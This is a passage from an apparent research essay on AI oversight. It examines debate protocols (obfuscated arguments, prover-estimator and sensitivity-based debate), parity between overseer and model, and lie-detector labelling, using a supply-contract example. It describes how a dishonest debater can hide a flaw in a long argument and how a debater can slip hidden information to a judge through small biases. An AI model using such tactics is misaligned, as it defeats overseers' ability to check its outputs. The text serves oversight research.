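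In practice, the overseer would have slightly more computing power than the AI and could examine the AI's activations and training. Christiano considered several designs, including debate, and thought none was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

### How debate avoids naming beliefs

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, states a goal for debate that doesn't mention beliefs. If a model can efficiently find the correct answer to a question, the procedure should favour that answer, using a manageable number of human judgments. The paper refers readers to ascription universality for the meaning of "everything the model knows", but nobody has to apply that definition during a debate, because the judge decides only which debater has found a flaw.

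The rules avoid some of the earlier disputes about belief. The judge decides which of two answers to a question is better, because it can be unclear whether a claim is true. For example, philosophers disagree about whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false, since France has no king. Similarly, overseers who ask about miasma could choose the more helpful of two answers without deciding whether the AI believes in miasma.

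Another rule, cross-examination, deals with a debater that makes an ambiguous statement and later picks whichever meaning suits it. The opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. If its answer conflicts with the debater's later one, the judge can see the inconsistency without knowing which answer the debater believed.

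Debate seems to help people somewhat. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while advice from a single expert arguing for one answer produced no such gain. Weaker language models acting as judges mostly didn't benefit, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. The human judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after debate, far from parity.

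### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found a more basic problem when they ran debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. Even if both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being flawed.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, which we know isn't prime although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor below some number N and none above N. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. If it always could, it could find the factors by trying different values of N. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest proof looks so different from the dishonest one. In their physics debates,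 the difference was much harder to see. Honest arguments could also take dozens of steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to reach the right verdict.

Suppose a model gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and it knows, in almost any sense of the word, that the conclusion is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. In the other 99% of cases, the argument looks sound to the judge, who doesn't find out that the conclusion is false.

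*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that a debater can't win with an argument like this. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. In the RSA example, the estimator could give both claims a probability of 50%, and the prover couldn't say which claim was wrong.

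The estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover for this to work. But some sound arguments now lose too. Suppose a proof needs 100 claims to be true and the estimator gives each one a 99% probability. If their errors are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover can show that any one claim deserves 100%, but this hardly changes the overall probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if it can find a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

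*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose an AI says that most of the 99 papers on a topic support its claim, and names 66 that it says do. If most of the 99 don't, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random then has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the AI had named only 50 papers, a single false example could change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The challenger may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the AI loses.

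When the debaters break each claim down again, these chances multiply. With three levels and a one in four chance at each, one debate catches a false claim 1 time in 64, so about 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time. If each claim breaks down into 99 others at each level, checking all the claims at the bottom would mean checking nearly a million. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this is guaranteed for every question. The earlier protocol guaranteed only that the estimator would have some winning reply to any given dishonest strategy, on average over many questions.

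Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that takes questions and returns answers. To handle more sensitive arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

The supply contract is an awkward case for these protocols. "Nothing in this contract harms the buyer" is true only if every clause is harmless, both alone and in combination with the others. An AI that defended a good contract clause by clause would lose, because one bad clause would make the claim false. It would need overlapping evidence, like a programmer running many tests that would each reveal the same bug. Showing that a contract is bad is much easier if the challenger knows where to look.

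Debate gives overseers only part of what the model knows. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising from data, and debate is designed to check the first kind. An experienced lawyer might rightly be 90% sure that a clause will cause trouble but be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check. A model could have many hunches like this, and an overseer who dominated its beliefs would need to take them into account.

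A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee that the overseer understands the reasons behind an output. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater often has several honest arguments that would win and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. In their mathematical model, a debater slightly biases its estimates in each round to convey information about an unrelated question. Small biases don't change who wins, but the amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Adding a check for persistent bias reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a debate about the supply contract, an AI could win by pointing to the two dates and still leave the judge with a misleading impression of the supplier.

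### When the meanings lead to different decisions

If we can't settle which meaning of "knows" is right, we can ask whether the overseer would make the same decision under all of them. The table applies the meanings considered so far to the supply contract. The last column assumes an overseer who learns what the model knew in that sense but has no time to work anything out for herself.

| Meaning of "knows" | Did the model know that the terms were bad for the firm? | Hurried overseer's decision |
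|---|---|---|
| Information someone could extract | Yes, if the reader may compare two dates | Reject |
| Information the model used | Only if the harm made a difference to the draft | Depends on a test |
| Beliefs that best predict its behaviour | Probably yes when asked, unclear from the draft | Reject if answers to questions count |
| Beliefs recorded in its activations | Unclear without a probe that works during drafting | Depends on the probe |
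| Beliefs held in this conversation or role | Perhaps not, even if it would spot the trap elsewhere | May approve |
| Information in the whole access table | Yes when asked about both clauses, unclear while drafting | Reject |
| Reasons that produced the clause | Not if it only copied suppliers' contracts | May approve |

The decisions differ, but an overseer with unlimited reflection, as the parity standard assumes, would reject the draft in every row. This decision therefore doesn't depend on there being a fact about whether the model knew.

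Suppose that page 88 says only that the supplier will announce its prices "on the usual date". The model's training text included the supplier's old price lists, all from October. The overseer has never seen them and can't learn the month from the contract. Whether she should approve the draft now depends on what "knows" means. If the model knows whatever someone could easily extract from it, an overseer with the same knowledge would learn about October and reject the draft. If the model knows only what it used, she may approve the draft, provided the model would have written the same one had the lists come from August.

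Christiano's approach would settle this case by making the overseer match both. If the model outputs "October" as soon as someone asks when the supplier announces its prices, asking is clearly a reasonable procedure, so she must take the date into account. She would then reject a bad contract whether or not the model had used the date. But if the date could be recovered only by combining hundreds of faint traces in the weights, it would be unclear whether doing so was a reasonable procedure, and the decision would remain unsettled. So indeterminacy does harm in approving outputs when the overseer can't see information that counts against an output and only a borderline procedure would find it.

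Overseers also have to decide what to do about the model. After rejecting the draft, the firm might keep using a model that had copied a bad habit, but not one that had deliberately worked against the firm. Google DeepMind's plan likewise treats misalignment and mistakes differently. Knowing as much as the model about contracts doesn't tell the firm which of these happened, because that depends on the model's own beliefs. The firm could test how the model drafts for a supplier, or after a warning about renewal clauses, and the results may be enough to decide whether to keep it. If two accounts of the model's beliefs predict the same results on all such tests, the firm has little practical reason to choose between them.

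### Why detectors still need a verdict

A serious objection to doing without a single set of beliefs comes from testing lie detectors. Researchers must label answers as lies or honest mistakes, and Smith and colleagues couldn't do so without first deciding what the model believed. A rule that considers every reasonable ascription of beliefs may label the same answer as both a lie and an honest mistake.

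Suppose a model gives 100 false answers. Sixty are lies under every reasonable ascription of beliefs, and the other 40 are lies under some ascriptions and mistakes under others. A detector flags the 60 and none of the 40. If the disputed answers are mistakes, it has caught every lie, but if they are lies, it has missed 40% of the lies. Researchers could report both figures, but a company deciding whether the detector is good enough to use has to choose one. It could leave out the disputed answers, as Christiano's clear-cases reply suggests, but the detector would then be untested on the answers that people most need help with.

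Shah and colleagues note the related problem that nobody knows how well truth probes will work on questions too hard for people to label. More expert labellers could help there, because researchers don't know the correct answers. They might not help in Smith and colleagues' case, where researchers haven't established what the model believed.

This objection applies less to debate. Researchers can test whether debate leads judges to correct answers by using questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, without having to label anything as a lie. But to test whether debate meets the parity standard, they also have to decide what the model knew. If a judge wrongly approves a contract, the debate may have failed to bring out something the model knew, or the model may not have known it. Only the first case would count against debate as a way of reaching parity.
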